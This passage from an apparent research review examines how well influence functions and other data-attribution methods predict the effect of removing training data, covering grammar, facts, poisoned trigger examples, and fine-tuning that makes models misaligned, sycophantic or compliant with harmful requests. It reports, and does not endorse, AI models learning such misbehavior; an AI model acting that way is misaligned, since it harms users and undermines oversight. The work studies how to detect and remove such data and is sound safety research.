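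Each test correlated the predicted influence of 500 random training examples with their effect under the PBRF, averaging over ten measurements. For the language model, the measurements were losses on particular completions, such as the reply about being shut down. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, the slower iterative method that earlier work relied on, and both agreed better than a plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several measurements.

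This is good evidence that EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature works, at least at 810 million parameters. But the paper's main findings concern models of up to 52 billion parameters, for which there was no such check. The 500 examples were also random, while the findings rest on the most influential sequences out of at least ten million. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A random 500 would contain about five sequences from that top 1%, and would have only a 5% chance of including one from the top 0.01%. No one retrained a model to see whether the influential sequences mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues say that work on pretraining in general had only assumed that influence functions work as intended.

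### Following the training path

Unrolled differentiation, the approach behind MAGIC, differentiates through the training steps, so it avoids most of the assumptions about the end of training. Suppose example $z$ appears in a batch of size $B$ at step $k$, where the learning rate is $\eta_k$ and the example's gradient is $g_k$. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ shifts the parameters by $-\epsilon\frac{\eta_k}{B} g_k$. Each later step $j$ multiplies this shift by $I - \eta_j H_j$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian on that step's batch. Later training therefore shrinks the shift quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and preserves it where the loss curves little. The effect on the final parameters is the sum of what remains of the shifts from every step at which $z$ appeared.

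The exact calculation needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, replaced it with a method called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. In a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\eta$, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ then gets the factor

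$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

where the classical influence function has $1/\sigma$. Take $\eta K = 10$. For a curvature of 10, both factors are 0.1. For a curvature of 0.001, the classical factor is 1,000 and SOURCE's is 9.95, because training stops long before the parameters can travel so far along a nearly flat direction. Damping has almost the same effect if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, since $1/(0.001 + 0.1)$ is 9.9. An ordinary damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, and the damping constant, which researchers usually choose by hand, corresponds to the length of training.

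SOURCE can also attribute behavior to an early stage of training that a later stage has partly overwritten. It multiplies the early contribution by $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$ to account for the later stage. With $\eta K = 10$ again, 99% of a shift survives along a direction with curvature 0.001, and less than 1% along one with curvature 0.5. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, which matters for language models because they go through pretraining, then SFT, then preference training.

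Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE with six saved checkpoints on tasks ranging from small regressions to GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and representation similarity on every task. When they averaged scores over ten runs, it was best on every task except CIFAR-10. They also created two settings that violate the assumptions of influence functions, and SOURCE did best in both. In the first, they trained for only three passes on data with 30% corrupted labels or targets, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which ignores curvature. In the second, they trained on one dataset and then another, and attributed the final behavior to the first dataset.

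The SOURCE researchers also took 100 test examples that models classified correctly under all five random seeds. For each one, they deleted the training examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained with three seeds to see whether the model now misclassified that test example. Deleting SOURCE's choices flipped more predictions than deleting those of the other methods, and the advantage was larger in the two difficult settings. This is counterfactual evidence, but for single classifications, which a few hundred similar images can decide. SOURCE also takes more compute than an influence function, by a factor of about the number of checkpoints.

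*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolling doesn't rely on convergence, but SOURCE gets its speed by assuming that gradients and curvature are stationary and independent within a segment. SOURCE's LDS on GPT-2 is far below MAGIC's in the comparison by Quirke and colleagues, which suggests that this assumption makes SOURCE much less accurate.

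### A negative result for fine-tuned language models

Li and colleagues report in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA and tested three gradient-based methods: LiSSA, DataInf (a fast approximation designed for LoRA) and a plain gradient dot product. They compared these with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely their activations match those of the test example.

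The first task was to trace a harmful reply back to 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones in the training data. With 20 harmless examples, every method ranked a harmful example first at least 92% of the time for Llama 2. With 230 harmless examples, the rate was 0.1% for the dot product, 0.3% for LiSSA and 7.3% for DataInf, which are all gradient-based methods, and 97.7% for representation similarity. The second task was to match a test example to training examples of the same class. On a dataset of emotions, the gradient-based methods were right about 27% to 33% of the time for Llama 2, compared with 88.5% for representation similarity, but on arithmetic problems all four methods were nearly perfect. The third task was to find poisoned examples that contained the same trigger phrase as the test prompt. The gradient-based methods succeeded about 72% of the time with one trigger and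 at most 43% with five.

Unlike most retrieval tests, the first task includes evidence that the labeled examples caused the behavior. The fine-tuned Llama 2 complied with 90.5% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone. The 20 harmful examples were clearly responsible, but the gradient-based methods ranked harmless ones above them. For Mistral, the example that representation similarity ranked first was harmful 96% of the time. However, its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples, about twice the share expected by chance, so deleting those 20 would have left most of the harmful data in place.

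The paper's only retraining test used the second task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the training examples that each method ranked most influential. On the emotion and grammar datasets, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. On arithmetic, every selection worked about as well as the full dataset.

Li and colleagues propose three causes. One is that LoRA models have low-rank Hessians, so they argue that $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the curvature correction has almost no effect. LiSSA and the dot product gave similar results, which supports this. But low rank alone is not enough, because gradients tend to lie along the few directions with high curvature, which are the ones the training data constrains. In a direction with a curvature of 1, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct factor is 0.91, while $1/\lambda$ is 10. Curvature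 also made a clear difference in the tests by Grosse and colleagues, who used a different approximation and set the damping separately for each layer. The failure may therefore come from the implementations that Li and colleagues tested.

The second proposed cause is incomplete convergence. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods was unstable during fine-tuning, while representation similarity remained accurate. This fits the non-convergence gap and SOURCE's advantage on undertrained models.

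The third objection is that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on harmless data each moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the harmful data raised compliance with harmful requests by 91 percentage points and the harmless data raised it by 0.24 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares only the lengths of the parameter changes. An influence function multiplies the change by the gradient of the target behavior, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects. A more serious form of the objection is that a reply's log-likelihood can change without a matching change in the rate of the behavior.

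### Estimators that sample or track stages

Some newer methods avoid inverting the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over nearby parameters $w$, which gives more probability to parameters with a low training loss and to those close to the trained values. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$ and $\phi(w)$ the quantity of interest. The influence of the example is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes as the example's weight increases, and this equals a covariance:

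$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w), \phi(w)\big).$$

If parameters with a higher loss $\ell_i$ on the example also tend to show less of the trait, measured by $\phi$, the covariance of $\ell_i$ and $\phi$ is negative and the influence is positive. We can estimate this covariance by taking small, noisy gradient steps around the trained weights and recording $\ell_i$ and $\phi$ at each point. If the training loss is quadratic in one parameter with curvature $H$, that parameter has variance $1/H$. If $\ell_i$ and $\phi$ have slopes $g$ and $f$, the influence is then $-fg/H$, which is the classical formula.

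The paper reports that the method matches or beats strong influence-function baselines at predicting the results of retraining. It also avoids a structural error in EK-FAC, which assumes that a layer's curvature factors into two matrices. That error remains however much data one uses. But the method's random steps may not explore the distribution properly, and nobody has a rigorous rule for choosing how tightly to hold the parameters near their trained values, even though this choice is part of how the method defines influence.

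The covariance suits traits because it uses only the values of $\phi$, not its gradient. In principle, $\phi$ could be the trait rate itself, measured by sampling and grading replies at each point, although this would take a lot of compute and the sampling noise might hide the covariance. The method would still not predict a cold start, because it too uses only models near the trained one.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that networks learn in stages and that an example's influence can rise and fall during training, with peaks at the transitions between stages. The argument is based on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models whose Hessians are not invertible. If the paper is right, a score computed at the final checkpoint can miss an example that mattered when the model first acquired a behavior. Removing the example might delay the behavior,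 prevent it, or do nothing if later data also teaches it, and the final gradient doesn't show which would happen.

### When the target itself is random

All the comparisons so far test predictions against the actual effect of retraining, which chance differences between training runs can hide. When Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE, the LDS of every method fell sharply when the subsets left out only one example, because the effect was too small to measure reliably even by averaging over many runs. A low correlation with leave-one-out retraining may therefore reflect an inaccurate prediction or an unreliable measurement.

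A removal test for a trait avoids this problem by deleting large groups of training examples, but this moves the model further from the point where the derivative is accurate.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting the distribution of outputs over training runs, which is well defined even when single runs vary and covers effects that an average hides. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model with a trait rate of 60% and the other half produce one with a rate of 30%, for an average of 45%. If deleting some examples reduces the share of high-rate runs to a quarter, the average falls to 37.5%. An influence function computed on one high-rate model might correctly predict that small changes in the weights of those examples leave its rate near 60%, and so miss the effect. Averaging scores over several independently trained models helps only if their combined local effects reflect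 a run's chance of ending up in each group.

### From small models to large ones

Retraining is practical mainly for small models, and data may affect larger models differently. Grosse and colleagues saw a shift from shared words to shared themes in larger models for the reply about being shut down, and also for a reply in which an AI assistant rejects a proposal to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness, warning of a "race to the bottom". For the second reply, the smallest model's most influential training sequence was a complaint about parody and misinformation that contained the same phrase, while the largest model's was a discussion of how to keep an AI agent from causing damage while exploring. Grosse and colleagues caution that even their largest model was smaller than the one that wrote the replies, and that they don't know how far their conclusions apply to that model.

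Paulo and colleagues' rankings of bad advice also differed from model to model. Neither result shows that retraining would affect the models differently. Removing a whole data source could change two models in much the same way even if influence scores rank its individual examples differently for each. Influence scores alone can't show whether it does, so a developer who uses a small model to choose which data to remove from a large model's training set still has to retrain the large model, or at least one close to it in size, to find out whether the choice was right.

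## What have retraining tests shown for facts and grammar in language models?

Facts and grammatical rules are easier to test than traits because researchers can identify in advance which training text should teach them. They can search a corpus for every sentence that contains a grammatical construction, or invent a fact and write the only documents that state it. They can also measure the result without sampling replies, by checking whether the model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one.

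### Grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check that their labeled sentences mattered. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular construction. One of the four constructions was the negative polarity item, a word such as "anymore" that needs a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore"). With 5.6 billion tokens, the model trained on all the text preferred the correct sentence in 86% of 100 test pairs. The model trained without the relevant sentences preferred it in 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

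They then took the test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences for each pair contained the construction. They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. For the largest model, K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was the best influence method on all four constructions. It reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about 50% for negative polarity items and for word order in questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Gradient similarity without curvature correction did worst. BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, scored 100% on reflexives. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in a word like "himself" or "herself", so word matching is enough.

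Many of the other high-ranked sentences contained part of the construction. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without the high-ranked sentences, so their experiment can't show whether such partial matches affect what the model learns.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test influence estimates for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five 67-million-parameter models from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they ranked all the sentences with EK-FAC and deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked ones that did not contain the construction itself, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained each model from its original initial weights, with the data in the same order.

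Accuracy on sentence pairs has no usable gradient, for the same reason that a trait rate has none. Dai and colleagues therefore used the margin $m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-)$, where $x^+$ is the grammatical sentence and $x^-$ the ungrammatical one, and attributed the loss

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$. The weight is 0.5 when the model favors neither option ($m = 0$) and 0.018 when it favors the correct one with $m = 4$, so the ranking mostly reflects pairs on which the model's preference is still weak.

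Removing the high-ranked sentences lowered accuracy on held-out pairs more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This happened for every phenomenon in every model, 75 comparisons in all. Averaged over the five models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences ranked highly for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by a median of 0.3.

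Removing either of two other groups of 60,000 sentences had less effect. One was the group that BM25 ranked highest. The other was a random sample of sentences containing the construction, which Dai and colleagues could test only for the five phenomena with enough such sentences. The comparison with the random sample is not quite even, because its sentences were not chosen by influence and many similar ones stayed in the corpus.

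These are cold-start results. In tests by Bae and colleagues, influence functions failed to predict such results for single random deletions, whereas Dai and colleagues deleted tens of thousands of the highest-ranked sentences.

The size of the drops is hard to interpret because they were largest for phenomena that the original models had barely learned (the rank correlation between original accuracy and extra drop was −0.78). On one type of question, the models began at 31%, which is below chance. Removal may have shifted weak preferences about the test's sentence templates more than it removed any knowledge of grammar. Dai and colleagues also warn that their validation does not mean the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. They compared the top of each ranking with control groups, which can show that top-ranked sentences have a larger effect than the controls, but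 not that a sentence with twice the score matters twice as much. The validation took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours.

### Tracing a fact that many documents repeat

A natural corpus may state a fact in one sentence or in thousands, and a researcher can't vary the number while keeping everything else fixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* avoids this problem by using invented facts. Its Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) adds new tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and uses LoRA to teach it 50 functions that each return the same value for every input. Between 1 and 50 documents describe each function, in formats such as a tutorial, a unit test or a cheat sheet. Because the tokens did not exist during pretraining, these documents are the only possible source of a correct answer.

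If *N* documents describe a function, recall is the share of them ranked in the top *N*. A random ranking scores 0.02 for any *N*.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients projected to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients projected to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeating a fact across more documents lowered the recall of both gradient methods, but much of TRAK's sharp drop came from compressing the gradients too far. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. Some of the decline may therefore come from each document having a weaker effect on the model, rather than from repetition itself. The number of facts mattered much less than the number of documents per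 fact, although EK-FAC's recall fell when the researchers doubled the number of facts to 100.

**Why the signal gets lost.** Most of a document's tokens have nothing to do with the fact, and the usual loss plays down the ones that do. Differentiating the loss as TRAK writes it, in terms of the log-odds $f$ of the correct token and its probability $p$, gives

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla f.$$

When a model has learned a fact well, it predicts the token that states the fact with a probability near 1, so that token's gradient is close to zero.

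Suppose a document has 240 tokens, of which ten state the answer and have $p = 0.99$, while the other 230 have $p = 0.5$. Suppose also that, with the gradient of $f$, each answer token adds 1 to the document's score and each other token adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. The answer tokens contribute 10 and the others typically add up to about 1.5 in either direction, so the document stands out. The ordinary loss multiplies every contribution by $1-p$, which reduces the answer tokens' total to 0.1 and the noise to about 0.8, so the document no longer stands out. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens doesn't help, because irrelevant tokens at 0.05 outrank answer tokens at 0.01.

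The benchmark's researchers therefore computed the training gradients from the negative log-odds, which removes the factor $1-p$, and scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. Together, these changes raised recall, averaged over all the settings, by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. With both changes, EK-FAC and a plain gradient dot product found essentially every document about the invented functions. On a harder task, in which the model had to learn rules for sorting objects into two queues, EK-FAC's recall rose only from 0.19 to 0.55.

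In another version of the dataset, the researchers paired each document with a one-line distractor that copied the wording of the test question and ended in the same answer, but named a different function. TRAK's recall fell to zero and EK-FAC's to 0.06 on average. One reason is that these methods average over a document's tokens, and a 12-token line has few irrelevant tokens to dilute its score. When the researchers summed the token scores instead, EK-FAC's recall rose to 0.44. Sindlinger and colleagues found a related problem with facts. Of the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences for each fact, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

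### Removing the documents behind a fact

The CATT researchers also ran a removal test on real facts. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model, mT5-small, to fill in names missing from 1.56 million training examples drawn from Wikipedia, then chose 50 facts that the model had learned from this training. The dataset's annotations identify 11,522 examples that state one of these facts, so the researchers deleted that many examples for each method, less than 1% of the data. They then retrained with eight seeds for the gradient methods and three for the two comparison groups.

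| Examples deleted | Share of fact-stating examples deleted | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts of the same kind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 14 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, original form | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 18% | 23 | 8 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
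| TRAK, original form | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| Gradient dot product, original form | 8% | 7 | 3 |

Deleting every example known to state the facts lowered the model's score by only 9 points, while deleting the examples selected with EK-FAC lowered it by 46, even though most of the examples stating the facts were left in place. The model must have learned much of what it needed from other examples. The last column shows that the influential examples also supported other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, so they seem to include text that teaches the model what kind of answer a relation takes.

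Nearly all of the improvement came from the log-odds. Restricting scores to the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction.

Sindlinger and colleagues also found that a language model can still learn facts after the text that states them is deleted. They deleted Wikipedia sentences that named both entities of a fact, along with sentences that named only one if that entity was not too common. On the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model knew 261 facts that the filtered model did not, but the net loss was only about 100, so the filtered model must have gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. Without "Warsaw" in the data, for example, "Prague" can become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Some gains may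 also be due to chance, since the researchers trained only one of each model and the two saw their data in different orders.

Jiao and colleagues designed a test that word matching could not solve. For 20 entities, they changed the answer in half of the training examples to a particular wrong one, such as Canada instead of Italy. A model trained on this data sometimes said that an Italian had died in Canada. For each method, they deleted the ten examples per entity that it ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how often the false answers remained. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the rate was 1% with gradient cosine similarity, 20% with representation similarity, 27% with BM25 and 33% with the gradient dot product. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the rate was between 12% and 18% for all seven methods.

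The methods' results on Llama 3.1 differ widely, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret. Jiao and colleagues tested only prompts that had drawn the false answer from the original model in all five samplings, so the rate before removal was 100% by construction. Each entity had roughly 60 false examples, yet deleting ten examples with even the worst method seemed to eliminate two thirds of the false answers. Ordinary variation between training runs probably caused part of this drop. The CATT researchers measured this effect in their own test. Their original model answered all 50 chosen facts correctly, but models retrained on the same data without deletions averaged 86%, so they measured every drop from 86%. The comparison of false answers has neither a control retrained on the full data nor a random-removal baseline.

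In two other experiments, Jiao and colleagues found the same mismatch between how well a method retrieves supporting examples and how much deleting its choices affects the model. On an older fact-tracing benchmark, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting examples for Llama 3.1 in its top 50, while the gradient method LESS placed only 4%. But deleting LESS's top ten examples for each fact left the model less accurate. It was correct 29% of the time, compared with 39% after deleting BM25's top ten.

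In the other experiment, on unsafe replies, representation similarity identified the unsafe training examples almost perfectly (an average precision of 0.99, against 0.63 for LESS). Jiao and colleagues then deleted each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained. On three test sets, the retrained models gave unsafe replies to 29%, 80% and 74% of prompts with representation similarity, and to 23%, 72% and 55% with LESS. LESS also had the lowest rates for the two smaller models, though often by only a few percentage points.

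### One training step in place of retraining

For models too large to retrain, Chang and colleagues use the one-step test described earlier, which they call a "tail-patch". They ran it on the Wikipedia sentences and on passages retrieved from the full 365-million-passage pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. Steps on TrackStar's top ten passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. But BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, with one in its top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with about half for TrackStar.

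This test favors gradient-based methods because they predict the effect of such a step. But ranking passages by the dot product raised the probability by only 0.04%, since long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highly. Rankings that also scaled each gradient to length one raised it by 1.95%. The test can also miss passages that mattered early in pretraining. If a fact appears in more than 10,000 passages, the model may have learned it early, so that another passage about it has little effect by the end. TrackStar retrieved fewer passages that state the fact when the fact was this common, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this saturation is partly responsible.

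The removal test on mT5-small gives some independent support for the ordering. The researchers retrained the model properly, and examples chosen by influence still had more effect than examples that state the fact. The relationship may weaken with scale, since Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer.

### Which lessons carry over to traits

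If researchers choose prompts because the original model showed a trait on them, the trait's rate will probably fall when they retrain, even if they delete nothing. The 14-point fall in the CATT experiment came from this effect alone. A removal test for a trait therefore needs a control, either fresh prompts or a model retrained on the full data with a new seed. Researchers can also measure neighboring behaviors, as the drop on related facts suggests. If removal reduces both validation of feelings and ordinary politeness, the deleted dialogues probably taught a general manner of speaking.

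Visible statements of a fact were a poor guide to why a model learned it, but it is less clear whether the same is true of visible examples of a trait. In Rosser and Lee's positive control, visible examples were an excellent guide, since the judge did far better than EK-FAC. This may be because the other data in that experiment, harmless dialogues, gave no support to misaligned answers, whereas a model can guess a person's nationality from thousands of texts that never mention that person. Ordinary conversation could encourage a habit like validating feelings in many indirect ways, so such habits may resemble facts in this respect. A trait might also have thousands of supporting examples, where CATT had at most 50 per fact, and this repetition could help the trait survive when some of them are removed.

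The token-level fix may not transfer to traits. CATT traces a single answer token, and the evidence for that token sits in a few places in each document. A reply validates someone's feelings through its whole wording, so there may be no small set of tokens to isolate. Switching to log-odds is easier to try because it changes only how the training gradients are computed, but none of these five studies tested it on a trait.

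Most traits have no equivalent of an invented fact, because pretraining text already contains people who comfort, flatter and refuse. Fine-tuning data is therefore rarely the only source of such behavior. Dai and colleagues could delete sentences from all of their models' training data, whereas a developer who filters SFT data changes only the last part of what a model is trained on.

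## When has removing high-scoring data changed a trait as predicted?

In several experiments, removing the data that a selector ranked highest weakened a trait, as predicted. Most of these experiments involved a trait that fine-tuning had just introduced, so the responsible data was in a dataset small enough to score in full and retrain on.

### Ranking bad advice against bad advice

Paulo and colleagues give the most detailed results, from the career-advice experiment described earlier. Their model was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 that had gone through SFT, and it gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before they trained it on the advice. The table shows what happened when they deleted a fifth of the advice, chosen in different ways, and retrained.

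| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | barely changed |
| Highest EK-FAC scores | about 40% |
| Lowest EK-FAC scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The two ends of the EK-FAC ranking differ by almost 15 points, far more than chance would produce with twelve models per condition. The two ends of the ranking by WildGuard, a safety classifier, differ by only a few points. EK-FAC also produced the larger gap on the automotive and educational advice datasets. Plain cosine similarity between gradients did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so correcting for curvature added little here.

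Training on only a slice of the ranking had a larger effect than deleting one. Models trained on the top tenth of the advice were about 20 points more misaligned than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the bottom tenth were about 20 points less misaligned. The trend across WildGuard's slices was similar but mostly less steep.

Low-scoring advice is still harmful. When Paulo and colleagues kept only 5% of the data, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they kept. Even 20% is far above the starting model's rate. This limits what deletion can achieve. Deleting the top-scoring fifth removes some of the strongest bad examples but leaves 80% of the data, and a random 5% is enough to misalign the model fully.

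The ranking was more useful when the dataset also contained harmless examples. Paulo and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of good and bad advice, then on only the 20% of the mixture with the lowest EK-FAC scores, and the model did not become misaligned. Training on the 20% that WildGuard rated safest gave the same result, while training on a random 20% produced a misaligned model.

Paulo and colleagues have no convincing hypothesis about why some bad advice contributes more to misalignment than other bad advice. Among the ten career examples with the highest influence scores, one tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming to study COBOL or get a certification in typewriting. Among the ten with the lowest scores, one recommends beginner Excel classes to a business analyst with nine years of experience. The first is absurd and the second only unhelpful, which fits the moderate correlation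 between influence scores and a judge's ratings of how wrong and overconfident the advice is. But choosing the training data by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence scores.

### Scores from one model, retraining on another

Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and computed the scores separately for each. In every model, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data left less misalignment than removing the lowest-scoring fifth. The gap was sometimes smaller than in OLMo 3, but for most models it was larger than the gap from WildGuard's scores.

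Filtering a model's training data with another model's scores also mostly shifted misalignment in the predicted direction, but by less than filtering with the model's own scores. This was true when OLMo 3 was retrained using scores from a Qwen 2.5, a Qwen 3 or a Llama 3.1 model of similar size, and when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was retrained.

Scores did not reliably transfer better between models of the same family. Some of the best scores for a Llama or Qwen model came from a model of another family and another size. Within Qwen 2.5, when model A's scores worked well for model B, B's scores did not necessarily work as well for A. A developer who scores data with a small or unrelated model can therefore expect some of the effect, but can't tell in advance how much.

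### Mixtures of harmful and harmless data

Kowal and colleagues tested whether a direction in the model's activations is a better target for influence estimates than a set of responses. They used four datasets, each half ordinary and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to GSM8K school math problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture with LoRA for one pass, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and sycophancy. They then ranked the training examples with four methods, removed the most or least influential ones, and retrained.

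In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions for both traits on both models. The Vector Filter and Projection Difference, which take less compute, did well when the flawed data resembled the evaluation. For the evil trait in Qwen, they beat influence functions on the medical advice and the opinions.

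The Vector Filter and Projection Difference did much worse on the mathematics data. One of the flawed solutions doubles a quantity that the problem says to halve, and gets 144 instead of 72. Nothing in that text sounds evil, so its activations need not point in the "evil" direction even if training on it makes the model worse. The Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Projection Difference was more robust than the Vector Filter but less reliable than influence functions.

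On Qwen, the faster scores were therefore less accurate where the harm was hardest to see. On Llama, influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods that use a direction. The best method also depended on the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference came first on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the untrained model was already slightly sycophantic, scoring about 5, and Projection Difference subtracts what the model already does, so it can pick out the examples that would make the model more sycophantic.

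Kowal and colleagues also trained on only the top 10% to 20% of a ranking, which often gave a more evil model than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, they report an evil score of about 1 for the full dataset and around 10 for the selected subset. This comparison exaggerates how much more strongly the selected examples produce the trait than other flawed examples do, because half of the full mixture is harmless and dilutes the rest. A random sample of the flawed half would be a stricter baseline. The result does show that a trait can be nearly invisible after training on a full dataset even when a subset of the data is enough to produce it.

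In another test, the researchers removed groups of examples that share a concept. They grouped the data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features that people can often interpret, then deleted whole groups in order of influence. Deleting groups in the order given by Concept Influence again shifted the evil score more than using the order given by influence functions, especially when the researchers removed between 25% and 80% of the data. The groups were broad, with the 20% of features that Concept Influence ranked highest covering 70% of the training examples.

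**Ordinary conversations.** In the same paper, Kowal and colleagues also ran a test on data that nobody had deliberately corrupted. They used the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of human-written dialogues, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on this data raised its score on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 38 to 67, and raised its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. They then trained on only the examples that each method ranked safest. With the Vector Filter's safest 5%, the model again scored 67 on MTBench, but its evil score was only 0.8.

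The equal MTBench score matters because a model that had learned less would also look safer. However, all of these evil scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that a small, selected dataset can be enough for good conversation with less harm, but it provides little evidence about whether filtering can remove a trait that has become common.

### Predicting a trait's shift from the data

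The direction-based scores in these experiments come from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025). A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait, such as evil. According to Kowal and colleagues, that paper showed that the vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will make a model take on the trait. Their own experiments support this, except for the flawed mathematics data, which harms the model even though the text doesn't read as harmful.

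*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for whole datasets. The researchers fine-tuned models on different kinds of data and measured how far each model's response activations moved along the evil direction. Models with larger shifts showed stronger evil behavior, and data written in an evil character's voice produced larger shifts than data that merely contained incorrect advice. But this shift can only be measured after training, by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, whereas Projection Difference can score data before any fine-tuning.

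In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted before training how DPO would change a model's responses. They used Dolci, the dataset behind Olmo 3's post-training, and a Llama 3.1 8B model they had fine-tuned on its SFT part. For each group of sparse-autoencoder features, they measured whether the accepted responses in the preference data activated it more than the rejected ones did. They then ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes. For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, they explained 58%, partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data and have little effect on the model.

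These are good predictions of how a whole dataset will change a model, but they don't rank individual pairs or estimate how the model would differ without particular pairs.

### A harmful behavior that nobody planted

The most realistic test comes from Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire, who studied how OLMo 2 learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that include a formatting constraint. No one designed any of the preference data to teach this behavior.

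They built their probe from machine-written requests but evaluated on 120 requests of this form from real user conversations, with 100 responses to each. For each selector, they removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared the resulting models with a model retrained on the unmodified data, and with retraining after removing random pairs.

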